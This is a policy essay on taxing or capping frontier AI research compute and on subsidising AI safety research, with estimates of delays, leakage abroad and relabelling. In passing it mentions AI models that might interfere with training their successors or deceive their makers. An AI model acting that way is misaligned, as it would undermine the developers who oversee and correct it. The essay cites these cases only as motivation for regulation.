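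thezvi would tax training runs alone, with a bill that rises faster than their size. That would encourage small models and leave ordinary use untouched, whereas a tax on each request to a model would encourage people to use the most powerful one to get more from every request. Final runs are only about a tenth of research compute, however, so most experiments would escape. That is why felipecalerof treats a limit on training runs as a backstop.

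The proposal has drawbacks, which felipecalerof acknowledges. Caps on individual companies restrain only the leaders, so followers would close the gap. Some body would also have to decide how tight the cap should be, and felipecalerof is unsure when to introduce it. A weak cap introduced early would be easier to tighten later, but officials might then use it when another policy would be better.

### Fixing shares, dates or risk

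The AI Futures Project lists taxes and subsidies among the ways to influence how companies use compute, but none of its four recommended options uses them. The simplest is a temporary pause, in which companies would use all their compute to serve outside customers. The second sets minimum shares, for example 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results the company publishes. The third would let companies use AI in their research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. The fourth, which the group prefers for the long term, would limit each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, for example to 1 percent per month, as judged by independent assessors.

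The minimum shares would leave 5 percent of compute for capability research. That is a 90 percent cut for a developer that now uses 50 percent, and Gan's formula gives a delay of about 15 months. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute, which would make the effective cut 80 percent and the delay about 10 months. With an elasticity of 1, a levy would have to be 400 percent to produce an 80 percent cut.

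A fixed share has the same weakness as a levy at a constant rate. The developer's total compute keeps growing, so its capability research keeps doubling every six months. The AI Futures Project concedes that most of the extra time from a fixed share would come at lower levels of capability, when it is worth less. The rule about older models does better on this point because it is most restrictive when models are improving fastest. It also delays when a model could interfere with the training of its successor. But auditors would have to decide which uses of AI count as research.

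Most AI research improves both safety and capability, and officials can't easily tell how much it improves each. Requiring publication is meant to spare auditors that judgment. If a company had to publish everything it did with its safety compute, it would pay the full cost of any capability work hidden there but share the benefits with its competitors. The AI Futures Project would start with a 5 percent minimum, low enough to do little harm if companies wasted all of it, and raise it once the rules worked.

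Gan compares these options in Weitzman's terms. Fixing a developer's shares of compute sets the dates when its models arrive, but the risk then depends on how productive safety research turns out to be, which nobody knows. A ceiling on monthly risk limits the risk, but the models arrive later if safety research goes badly. A levy on compute guarantees neither the dates nor the risk.

A government may want to guarantee limits on both risk and delay, for instance a cap on monthly risk and no more than 12 months of delay. In Gan's scenario, safety research would have to cut the danger of the final model by a factor of about 57 to meet the risk limit. That would take at least 17.2 months at the productivity Gan assumes, even if the developer used all its compute for safety. The full period plus the permitted delay is 30 months, so no rule could guarantee both limits if safety research were less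 than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

Gan also describes a policy that comes close to the best possible. The developer would use all its compute for safety research for a year, then follow its original development path a year late. Since compute quadruples in that year, the original path would use only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest could go to safety. If safety research were 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the probability of catastrophe would be 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers would get nothing for 30 months. The probabilities depend on the AI Futures Project's guesses about risk, which are much higher than the median of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. They are therefore more useful for comparing policies than for estimating the risk itself.

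In this scenario, any slowdown, whether by tax or by limit, is valuable only if people use the extra time well. Some of the danger comes from each step to a stronger model, and some from every month that a dangerous model is running. Slower progress leaves the first kind unchanged and adds to the second. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares that delayed the endpoint by a year would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

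### When developers and officials disagree about the danger

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows why the tax economists often recommend, one equal to the harm an activity causes, fails when AI developers are more optimistic than the government and officials cannot see the developers' beliefs. Its model has one developer, who can release a system to everyone at once or test it on some users first.

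A government could tax the harm after it happens. Suppose a developer expects to earn $5 billion from a release that it thinks will do $1 billion of harm, while officials expect $10 billion of harm. The developer expects to owe $1 billion, so it goes ahead. The tax would work if the developer agreed with officials about the risk, because it would then expect to owe $10 billion and would cancel the release. A developer that is certain its system is harmless expects to owe nothing, so the tax won't deter it.

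Charging a developer in advance for the harm that officials expect solves only part of the problem, because the developer also decides how widely to test. An optimistic developer expects good results from a test, so it overvalues the information a large early release would bring. The correct tax has to offset that optimism, so it depends on how optimistic the developer is. If officials ask, the developer has a reason to overstate its worries, because that lowers its tax.

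Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that officials should decide whether a system needs testing, then use the results to approve or withdraw it. This doesn't require knowing what the developer believes. They also report that Gans (2025) instead found that taxes set in advance can produce the best outcome. The developers in Gans's model did not have private beliefs about the harm.

This is a bigger problem for taxes meant to match the harm exactly than for a levy meant only to slow research, because even an optimistic developer has to pay for its compute.

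Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) studies a different limitation: one rate has to cover many uses. In their model, industries adopt a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous, and some can't give it up afterwards. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up as time passes without a disaster. Taxes that differ between industries can achieve this, but a single rate generally cannot. If separate rates are impractical, it may be better to temporarily ban the technology in the industries where it could do the most harm.

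Acemoglu and Lensman are writing about the use of AI rather than research on it, but a levy on all compute is likewise a single rate, charged equally to a hospital and a frontier laboratory. They also find that society should often adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's power, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the long-run gains.

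### What taxes offer that limits do not

Taxes may be easier to pass in the United States than a hard cap on research compute. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can approve tax measures through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while opponents can block most other bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to proceed. A cap would probably need those 60 votes.

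A levy designed purely to slow research might not qualify for reconciliation either. Senate rules let any senator challenge a reconciliation measure whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its real purpose. A levy that applied only above a high threshold would raise almost nothing if developers stopped just below it. A flat levy that raised several billion dollars a year would be more likely to qualify, and the revenue could pay for oversight or safety work.

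Tax authorities already know how to assess, collect and audit taxes, and companies know how to file them, whereas a cap would need a new regulator or auditors inside the companies. Officials can also adjust a tax through its rate, thresholds, exemptions and credits. Faivre and Cen add that governments can tax something measurable without defining AI or telling companies how to build it, although for a levy on research compute someone would still have to decide what counts as research.

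A modest levy could also show how frontier developers respond to a tax on research compute, which nobody has measured. If a 25 percent levy cut research compute by 20 percent, the elasticity would be about 1, and a larger levy could delay development by several months. If it cut research compute by 2 percent, the elasticity would be about 0.1, and officials would know that they needed a fixed limit. A 2 percent change would be hard to detect, however, because research compute quadruples every year. Officials would need to compare each developer's research compute with its plans from before the levy, or with that of similar developers that did not have to pay it.

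Faivre and Cen also warn that companies may treat a tax as a fee and pay it instead of changing their behavior. At the elasticities that seem most likely for frontier developers, any tax rate now before Congress would have roughly that result. If Congress had the votes for a tax but not for a cap, it could approximate a cap by taxing research compute above some level at 1,000 percent or more. Few developers would pay that rate for long, so the threshold would matter far more than the rate.

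## Relocation, reclassification and foreign rivals

The delay estimates above assume that research which a levy prices out of the United States happens nowhere else. Companies may instead move some of it abroad, or continue it at home and reclassify the spending in their accounts. Foreign rivals that pay no levy may also gain ground. If half the lost research reappeared abroad, even a levy that ended research on American chips would delay Gan's endpoint by only about four months.

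### Research that moves

By 2006, 32 American states offered a research credit. *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (Wilson, 2009) compared company research in each state from 1981 to 2004 with the cost of research there and in other states. In the long run, a 1 percent fall in a state's own cost raised research there by about 2.5 percent, and a 1 percent fall in other states' costs lowered it by about as much. State credits mostly drew research away from other states and left the national total roughly unchanged.

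Wilson's evidence is stronger for movement between states than for the national total. The precise estimates of the total use a simple time trend to account for national changes, and they are still consistent with an elasticity of up to about 0.4. With a separate control for every year, the estimates are too imprecise to use. Wilson also left open how easily research moves between countries.

Knoll, Riedel and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-border effects of R&D tax incentives*, used European multinationals' patents from 2000 to 2012 to study whether tax changes move research between countries. They counted patents, adjusted for quality, in the country where the inventors worked. When a standard index of research tax costs rose by 0.1 in a country, or about 11 percent of the index's average, a company's patents there fell by 8.6 percent. When the index rose by the same amount at the company's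 other sites, its patents in the first country rose by 9.3 percent. After the largest reforms in the data, the typical company's worldwide patents fell by only 0.3 to 2.2 percent for each 0.1 rise in the index.

The share that moves depends heavily on where a company does most of its research. Knoll and colleagues give the example of a company with 100 patents at one site and 10 at another. If tax costs rise at the large site, it loses 8.6 patents and the small one gains 0.9, so only about a tenth of the loss reappears. A frontier developer with most of its compute in the United States resembles this company. If costs rose at the small site instead, the same percentages would imply that it lost less than one patent while the large site gained nine. That is hard to believe, so averages across thousands of sites are a poor guide to a company with one dominant location.

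Lower taxes abroad can even increase research at home. *Spillover from the Haven* examined patent boxes, which tax income from patents at a low rate. When a country did not require companies to do the research locally, its patent box raised research at their other sites by about 1 percent for each percentage point of tax difference. *Corporate Income Tax, IP Boxes and the Location of R&D* (2024) found that a higher profit tax could increase local research in countries with patent boxes, because companies deducted research costs at the high rate and paid the low rate on some of the resulting income. A levy on compute gives companies no such advantage, because they owe it whether or not the research makes money.

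American companies' research spending abroad rose 108 percent between 2013 and 2023, and their research spending in China rose 127 percent, according to ITIF (2025). The total rise abroad is about 7.6 percent a year, but the figures don't show how much of it replaced research in the United States.

The tax code already makes it expensive for profitable American companies to move research abroad, because they must still spread deductions for foreign research over 15 years, as Ashraf and Cole of the Tax Foundation explain. At an interest rate of 8 percent, the delay raises the after-tax cost of $100 of research from $79 to about $87.50, or 11 percent. That is more than the 7 percent a 10 percent levy on compute would add in the running example. But a company that pays no corporate tax loses little from slower deductions, so the rule would deter Google more than OpenAI or Anthropic.

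### How movable frontier compute is

A developer could avoid a levy on chips in the United States without moving its researchers, because an engineer in San Francisco can run an experiment on chips in Finland. But the supply of chips abroad is limited. The United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, and the European Union less than 5 percent, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026). Replacing a tenth of American capacity abroad would require other countries to expand theirs by 30 percent.

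New capacity also takes time to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes 22 months to go from project approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Gan's period lasts 18 months, so a foreign data centre approved on its first day would probably open after the endpoint. Some projects are faster, such as OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, where the company switched on the first phase in 13 months.

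Phillips-Robins and colleagues also estimated the value of a 100-megawatt American data centre at about $10 billion over 12 years and modelled what would reduce that value.

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| A one-year delay in opening | $550 million |
| Doubling of electricity prices | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with 60% passed on to buyers | $172 million |
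| End of the immediate deduction for equipment | $61 million |

They conclude that speed matters more than taxes, but a levy could be larger than any tax in the table. Their data centre earns nearly $200 million a month when it opens, so a 10 percent levy on its sales would take up to $240 million in the first year. By the third or fourth year, the levy would have cost the owner more than a one-year delay would. Companies that expected the levy to last would have good reason to build their next data centres elsewhere.

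The same model is the best evidence here on state tax breaks for data centres. Losing them costs an owner about as much as a seven-month delay, so a state without tax breaks could still win a project by connecting it to the grid seven months sooner. But this is an estimate of owners' losses, not a measure of how many have moved. Virginia's new electricity tax could provide evidence of actual moves if operators start choosing neighbouring states. Many of the taxes that Ramzanali lists are state or local, and those are the easiest to avoid by moving.

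Export rules could limit some relocation, because the US government could refuse to license shipments of advanced chips to a country that tried to attract developers seeking to avoid the levy.

A developer could escape the charge most quickly by swapping work between existing data centres, running its experiments on chips abroad and serving foreign customers from the United States. If a tenth of the $40 billion that the developer in the running example spends on compute went to sites abroad, it could do $4 billion of its $22 billion of research there, or 18 percent, without moving any chips. Slower responses for foreign customers and local data rules would discourage some of this swapping. The government could prevent it by charging each company for its research compute worldwide, but auditors would then need access to foreign sites.

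### If half of the lost research reappears abroad

Wilson's estimates imply that almost all displaced research moves, while the two-site example implies that a tenth of it does. A reasonable case to work through is that half of it moves.

A 10 percent levy on research compute cuts the developer's $20 billion of capability research by 2.1 percent, or $420 million, at the middle elasticity of 0.3. If half of that $420 million of research continues abroad, the delay falls from about four days to two. Leakage makes more difference at high levy rates. This table uses an elasticity of 1 and treats compute as the whole cost of research.

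| Levy | Fall in American research | Fall in the developer's total research | Delay with no leakage | Delay with half reappearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 40% | 20% | 3.0 months | 1.3 months |
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 4.1 months | 1.7 months |
| 400% | 80% | 40% | 10 months | 3.0 months |
| High enough to end American research | 100% | 50% | No endpoint | 4.1 months |

Delaying the endpoint by three months would require a levy of 400 percent instead of 67 percent. No levy, however high, would delay it by 12 months.

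Appelt and colleagues measured research within each country, so their elasticities may already include some leakage, meaning research that moved from one country to another. If half of the response they found was leakage, the middle elasticity of 0.3 would correspond to a worldwide elasticity of 0.15.

The figures in the table apply when the same company does the research abroad. If a foreign rival rented the spare chips instead, the American developer would still be delayed by 4.1 months under a 100 percent levy, but the rival would speed up.

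### Research under another name

A levy on research compute also gives a developer a reason to report some of its research as serving customers. If the developer in the running example relabelled a tenth of its research, it would save $220 million a year under a 10 percent levy and $2.2 billion under a 100 percent one. Its reported spending on customers would rise 12 percent, from $18 billion to $20.2 billion, with no increase in customers.

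felipecalerof suggests a rough check, which is to subtract the compute used for customers from all the compute a company owns and treat the rest as research. This only helps if the figure for customers is right. Officials could test that figure against the number of tokens the company bills for, but the compute needed per token changes quickly as models improve, so a 12 percent discrepancy might not stand out.

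Cloud companies already log how much compute each customer uses and whether the job is training or inference, according to *Position*, a paper in favour of token taxes. Tax authorities could compare those logs with what developers report. Google runs its own data centres, so no independent company holds such logs for it.

Chip counts and electricity use limit how much compute a company can hide, though they can't show what a chip is working on. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the Abilene site was running an estimated 100,000 chips by December 2025, with more than 200 megawatts of capacity, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. A company that declared half as many chips at a site with that much power would need to explain the difference. The timing of power use could also help, because customers are busiest during the working day. Chips that supposedly serve customers but run at full power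 all night would deserve a closer look, though some customers do send large jobs overnight.

The AI Futures Project would go further and give auditors the same access as a trusted employee. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh. It also mentions network taps, which monitor data moving between machines, but warns that they could compromise customers' privacy.

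Synthetic data is harder to classify. A developer can have one model write millions of worked solutions and then train the next model on them. If it hires another company to generate the solutions, the work looks like ordinary customer service in that company's accounts. The AI Futures Project would forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or to train on customers' data. felipecalerof would count any compute that a company controls, including access to other companies' models, if the output helps its research. That rule suits a levy better, because officials can add the purchase to the company's bill. But the rule would miss records of customers' conversations, which take no extra compute to produce and can be valuable for training.

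A levy with a threshold gives companies a reason to split. Under the levy described earlier, which starts at $11 billion of research compute a year, the developer in the running example would owe $6.9 billion if the elasticity were 0.3. If it divided its research equally between two companies, neither would owe anything. The rules for the existing research credit treat companies under common control as one taxpayer, and a levy could use the same rule. Two companies with separate owners that shared their results would be harder to catch. Signs would include joint cloud contracts, staff who move back and forth, and models that one company licenses to the other for very little.

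### Choosing what to count

A tax charged on a poorly chosen unit lets companies pay less without doing less research. If the tax is per chip-hour, a chip that is twice as fast does twice the research for the same amount. If the tax is on spending, a company that owns its data centres can charge itself a low price for computing. felipecalerof's preferred unit, the number of calculations, avoids both problems, but the rules would have to specify how to count calculations that use lower-precision numbers.

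Tokens are a worse unit for research. Each developer has its own tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, and the number of tokens in the same sentence can vary by model and language. If a developer fitted 25 percent more text into each token, it would pay 20 percent less on the same text under a fixed charge per token. *Position* proposes charging a percentage of the customer's bill, which would avoid much of this problem. That doesn't work for research because there is no customer to bill.

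Companies could also report false counts. *Position* describes developers that count the same text in a more favourable way, secretly substitute cheaper models or use reasoning tokens that auditors can't see. It proposes that auditors first try to verify counts from outside, then charge a standard amount based on typical use, and inspect the model itself only as a last resort. Nobody has solved the first two steps yet, so for now auditors would have to inspect the model.

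### The argument that rivals would win

ITIF argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that an American tax would send investment abroad, to data centre sites in countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, without hindering AI development worldwide. Reason Foundation similarly warns in *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* that more expensive computing would harm American competitiveness. The economist Pascual Restrepo objects instead to raising costs. "Why do you want to increase the cost of all of that?" he asked The Wall Street Journal, according to Economic Forces. His objection applies more strongly to a tax on all computing than to a levy on frontier research.

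ITIF is probably right about where some new data centres would go, but there is too little capacity abroad to replace American research quickly. The more serious worry is China, which already has developers close to the frontier. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes a Chinese strategy of spreading cheap, nearly frontier-level open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies typically sell tokens for less than a fifth of the American price, according to Baker's *The Silicon Valley-Chinese AI Football Game is Tied 28-28* (2026).

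With a price gap that wide, a 3 percent token tax would hardly change customers' choices. If an American model costs $10 and a Chinese one $2, the tax raises the American price to $10.30, but most customers who care only about price have already switched. A tax of 50 or 100 percent might have more effect. felipecalerof notes that open-weight models limit how high a tax on using AI can go before businesses run their own models instead, and *Position* adds that tax authorities would struggle to find those businesses. A levy on research alone doesn't give customers this reason to leave, though they might eventually leave if American models improved more slowly.

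Supporters of a slowdown reply that China is partly following the United States, so Chinese developers would also lose some of the progress they get from American methods and from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers lead by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the Americans stopped completely. There is also some evidence from other industries. Raabe, Riedel and Voget (2023) found that when a country gave research tax incentives, foreign firms benefited from the resulting knowledge. A levy should therefore also reduce what foreign firms learn.

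By the AI Futures Project's figures, a year's halt uses up a lead of four to eight months, so each month of delay shortens the lead by a third to two thirds of a month. The 4.1-month delay from a 100 percent levy, with an elasticity of 1 and no leakage, would shorten it by 1.4 to 2.7 months. A 10 percent levy with the middle elasticity would shorten it by less than three days. Apart from Senator Sanders's stock levy, the tax rates now before Congress would barely shorten it. The objection matters for a levy high enough to cause a year's delay, which would use up the whole lead.

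These are the AI Futures Project's estimates, and the trade-off would worsen if Chinese developers came to rely less on American work. The group accepts that a slowdown in the United States alone can gain at most about a year. It argues that the government could lift the restrictions if China were about to take the lead, and that companies could use the time to secure their models against theft. A developer that races ahead with poor security may only let China steal its best models sooner.

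felipecalerof would consider a slowdown if the American lead grew or if other countries agreed to join one. Joint action would also stop research from moving to the countries that took part. *Position* recommends that smaller countries introduce token taxes together, because the United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed digital services on their own. The United States could start from a stronger position, since it hosts most of the compute and would not need many partners to cover nearly all of the rest outside China. An agreement that included China would be much harder to reach and to verify.

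### Signs that a levy is failing

Officials could watch for several warning signs, though each has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Possible leak | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's research compute falls in the United States but not worldwide | Relocation | Foreign data centres that it ordered before the levy have opened |
| Compute booked to customers grows faster than billed tokens | Research under another name | Newer models use more compute for each answer, or more people use free versions |
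| Spending on outside data jumps | Synthetic data from suppliers | The developer is buying more work written by people |
| Several related companies report just under the threshold | Splitting | They were separate businesses before the levy |
| Chinese models close the gap faster than before | Rivals gaining ground | Chinese developers have found better methods of their own |

Officials can't judge any of these changes without figures from before the levy. They could get them by requiring developers to report their chips, power use and how they divide their compute, starting a year in advance. But developers would know why the figures were being collected, and some might label more work as serving customers that year so that later relabelling didn't show up as a change. Cloud companies' logs from before the levy was announced would be harder to manipulate.

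## Paying developers to do more safety research

A tax on capability research works less well when companies move the work abroad or report it as something else. A government could instead make safety research cheaper, which gives companies no reason to move. But to triple safety research at a frontier developer, a tax credit would probably have to cover at least two thirds of the cost. The average American research credit covers about 8 percent, and the most concrete proposal for a safety credit would cover 25 percent. A very generous credit would also reward developers for labeling other work as safety research, and some real safety research makes models more powerful.

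### How much safety research developers do now

The most useful figure is still Anthropic's estimate, published in September 2026, that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). If research takes between 55 and 73 percent of Anthropic's compute, safety compute costs $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion a year at the company's third-quarter rate of spending.

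The figure covers only one week and leaves out salaries. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that the share of compute does not measure the total effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor numbers like this one.

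Other estimates are lower. *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, estimates that AI companies spend between tens and hundreds of dollars on capability for every dollar they spend on safety. A ratio of 100 to 1 would put safety at about 1 percent, while Anthropic's figure implies about 16 to 1 for compute. Both could be right, because Anthropic stresses safety more than most of its rivals.

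OpenAI made the best-known promise to do more safety research. In July 2023 it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to controlling AI systems smarter than people. Its new Superalignment team never got close to that, according to half a dozen sources interviewed by Kahn (2024) in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips, and OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. A New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

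Nobody had defined the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. The promise was also based on OpenAI's compute in July 2023, so it became a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's compute has tripled every year since, as its spending has, the whole 20 percent would be less than 1 percent of its compute three years later. A government that wants a lasting increase should therefore define its target as a share of current compute.

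Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called on companies in 2024 to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The developer in the running example spends $2 billion a year on safety compute and $20 billion on capability research, so safety makes up 9 percent of the total. To reach a third without cutting capability research, it would have to spend $10 billion on safety, five times what it spends now. Tripling safety research to $6 billion would bring the share to 23 percent.

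### How prices have changed the direction of research

No government has offered a large credit for AI safety research, so the evidence comes from cars, carbon and drugs.

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, studied car patents from 80 countries over several decades. They estimated the fuel price relevant to each company based on the countries where it usually patented. A 10 percent higher fuel price, including tax, was associated with about 10 percent more patents for clean technology, such as electric and hybrid cars, and about 6 percent fewer for combustion engines. Companies that already had many combustion patents tended to keep producing them. In one simulation, after a lasting 40 percent rise in fuel prices, the stock of clean technology took about 15 years to catch up with the stock of dirty technology.

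Carbon prices had a smaller effect. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) compared companies covered by the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, with similar companies outside it. By 2009 the market had raised low-carbon patenting at the covered companies by up to 10 percent, without reducing their other patents. Because these companies produced only a small share of Europe's low-carbon patents, the European total rose by just under 1 percent.

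These results probably overstate how well a safety credit would work. Expensive petrol increases demand for electric cars, whereas a credit lowers the cost of safety research without increasing demand for safer models. The US tax credit for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, is a closer comparison. It covered half the cost of clinical trials for these drugs from 1983 until the 2017 tax law cut the rate to a quarter.

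*Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Yin, 2008) estimated that the orphan drug law raised the yearly number of new trials for established rare diseases by 69 percent. If the law's tax credit, which halved the cost of trials, caused all of that rise, the elasticity was about 0.75. The true response to the credit was probably weaker, because the law also gave each orphan drug seven years without competition. The rise lasted only for the more common of the rare diseases, and not for the rarest, where few patients would buy the drug.

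Much AI safety research, like research on the rarest diseases, earns little for the company that does it. Developers already have good commercial reasons to stop a model from leaking customers' data or inventing facts, but they have much less commercial reason to study models that might deceive their makers several years from now. If a project would earn a developer 30 cents for each dollar spent, a 50 percent tax credit would not make it worthwhile, but an 80 percent credit would.

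In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) is more hopeful about the comparison. Drug companies already had plenty of money in 1983, and the credit changed which projects they chose. Arbel argues that a safety credit would likewise influence how research directors allocate new chips, but does not estimate how strongly developers would respond. Kahn's account of OpenAI supports part of the argument, since the Superalignment team had ambitious ideas but lacked the chips to test them.

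The only advantage AI may have over cars or drugs is that developers could respond to a subsidy faster. OpenAI was reviewing its compute budget every quarter, so it could have moved chips to safety research within months. Hiring and training safety researchers takes longer, and part of any credit would go into their pay.

### How large the credit must be

If a credit pays a share *c* of the cost of safety research and the elasticity is *e*, safety research grows by a factor of

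$$(1-c)^{-e}$$

With an elasticity of 1, a 50 percent credit halves the cost and doubles the research. The table gives the credit needed to double or triple the research, and the bill for tripling it from $2 billion to $6 billion in the running example. The figures are for a developer that gets no credit now and can use the new one in full.

| Elasticity | Credit needed to double | Credit needed to triple | Government's cost of tripling | Developer's own spending after tripling |
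|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | 97% | $5.8bn | $0.2bn |
| 0.5 | 75% | 89% | $5.3bn | $0.7bn |
| 0.75 | 60% | 77% | $4.6bn | $1.4bn |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | $4.0bn | $2.0bn |
| 2 | 29% | 42% | $2.5bn | $3.5bn |

The middle elasticity of 0.3 used for levies is probably too low here, because it describes how a company changes its total research, and moving chips from one kind of research to another is easier. The orphan drug estimate of 0.75 and the fuel price result of about 1 both describe shifts between kinds of research. They suggest that tripling safety research would take a credit of roughly 67 to 77 percent, though developers might respond less if they see little private value in the work.

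At any elasticity below 1, the developer spends less of its own money on safety than before. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would save $1.3 billion a year, and the government would pay $5.3 billion for $4 billion of extra research. A developer short of cash might spend the saving on capability research. That would raise capability research by almost 7 percent and, by Gan's formula, bring the endpoint forward by about 11 days. A developer with easy access to money would have less reason to do this, because it presumably already funds all the capability research it thinks is worth the price.

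The usual economic case for research credits does not support a rate as high as 67 percent. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a credit of 14 percent would be right if research returns twice as much to society as to the company, and 21 percent if it returns four times as much. Supporters of a 67 percent credit would have to argue that safety research is unusually valuable to people outside the company. That argument is reasonable if the research reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would mostly harm people who own no shares in the company, but a tax committee can't check it against past returns.

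A government could spend less by paying only for safety research above the developer's current 9 percent share of research compute. In the running example, a 73 percent credit on the excess would give the developer the same incentive as a 67 percent credit on all its safety research, and would cost $2.7 billion instead of $4 billion. It would also slightly discourage capability research, because every extra $100 of capability compute would make another $9 of safety research ineligible, costing the developer about $6.70 in credit. That is close to the 7 percent rise in cost from a 10 percent levy on compute.

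### The proposals so far

In March 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation began pressing Republicans to include its proposed tax credit for AI safety research in that year's budget bill, according to Axios (2025). Congress passed the bill without it. The group's memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), describes a 25 percent credit for companies that spend more on safety and security research than in the previous year, publish their findings and maintain a public policy for managing risks as their models improve. The Treasury would run it, with advice from agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it would expire after ten years.

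A 25 percent credit would raise safety research by 9 percent if the elasticity is 0.3, and by 33 percent if it is 1. Safety compute in the running example would rise from $2 billion to between $2.2 billion and $2.7 billion.

In the group's own explanation, the credit is much smaller. *AI Security Tax Incentives*, by Haykel, gives the example of a hypothetical developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel treats 25 percent of that, or $10 million, as income exempt from tax. At a 21 percent tax rate, the exemption saves the developer $2.1 million, about 5 percent of the cost of the research, whereas an ordinary credit would save it the full $10 million. Any bill based on the proposal would have to specify which of these it means.

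The condition about the previous year's spending creates a cliff. If the imaginary developer had spent $39.9 million the year before, its last $100,000 of research would bring in the whole $10 million, and it would get nothing if it fell just short. The condition would hardly matter for a frontier developer whose compute quadruples every year, because its safety spending would rise even if safety's share of research fell by half.

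The credit would also be worth little to OpenAI and Anthropic, which owe no federal income tax, unless the government paid it in cash or let companies sell it, as Haykel suggests. Otherwise, most of the money would go to Google and Meta. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, 2023) finds that favouring some developers over others can backfire, using a model in which competing developers divide their spending between safety and performance. In the model, a subsidy to a developer that cares much more about safety than its rivals often makes the outcome safer, while a subsidy to one that cares only somewhat more can often do harm. The model covers subsidies to whole companies. A credit tied to safety spending should do better, except where it replaces money the company would have spent on safety anyway.

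Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would add a credit for customers who buy certified safe AI products. Arbel gives the example of 10 percent off each token. If all of a developer's products qualified, the credit would act as a subsidy at more than three times the rate of Casar's token tax. For the developer in the running example, with revenue of about $73 billion, it would cost $7.3 billion a year, far more than it would cost to triple the developer's safety compute. The credit would make certified products easier to sell, but the developer could also spend the extra revenue on capability research.

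### Research that changes only its name

Under China's large InnoCom programme, a company that reports enough research spending pays corporate tax at 15 percent instead of the standard 25 percent. For companies with large sales, the threshold is 3 percent of sales. A company with sales of 1 billion yuan, profits of 100 million yuan and research spending of 29 million yuan reaches the threshold by reporting another 1 million yuan of research, which saves it about 10 million yuan in tax.

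Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found that many companies reported research spending just over the threshold for a tax cut. Other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at the threshold, which suggests that companies had relabelled ordinary costs as research. They estimated that 24.2 percent of the reported research spending was relabelled. The rest was real and made the companies more productive.

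If a quarter of the $6 billion of safety research in the running example were other work relabelled as safety research, the real total of safety research would be about $4.5 billion, a little more than double the starting point instead of triple. The government would still pay for all $6 billion.

AI developers would have more to gain than most companies from relabelling their research. If the developer in the running example relabelled a tenth of its capability research as safety research, it would collect $500 million a year from a 25 percent credit and $1.3 billion from a 67 percent one. Arbel argues that it would be irrational for AI companies to devise elaborate schemes to divert modest subsidies, because they already spend as much as they want on capabilities and have reputations to protect. That answers the worry that the credit would pay for new capability research, but a company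 could still claim the credit by doing exactly the research it had planned and describing some of it as safety research.

A credit is easier to police than a levy in one way. Auditors of a credit only have to examine the projects for which a company claims money, whereas auditors of a levy must search all of the company's compute for hidden research. Relabelled research would also be easier to spot under a credit. Reporting a tenth of capability research as safety research would double the reported safety total, whereas reporting a tenth of all research as customer use would raise the customer total by only 12 percent.

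The proposed definitions would make the auditors' work hard, however. Haykel's eight qualifying areas include data privacy, fairness, protection against attacks and research on how people work with AI. Developers already do a lot of this to sell their products. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would start with broad but verifiable categories of spending and refine them later, according to the tax scholar Narotzki's review of a 2025 draft of their article. They concede that AI safety lacks the clear regulatory endpoints of drug research. Even under the drug rules, Yin found in a later paper, companies also used the orphan drug credit for narrow subdivisions of common diseases, which counted as rare.

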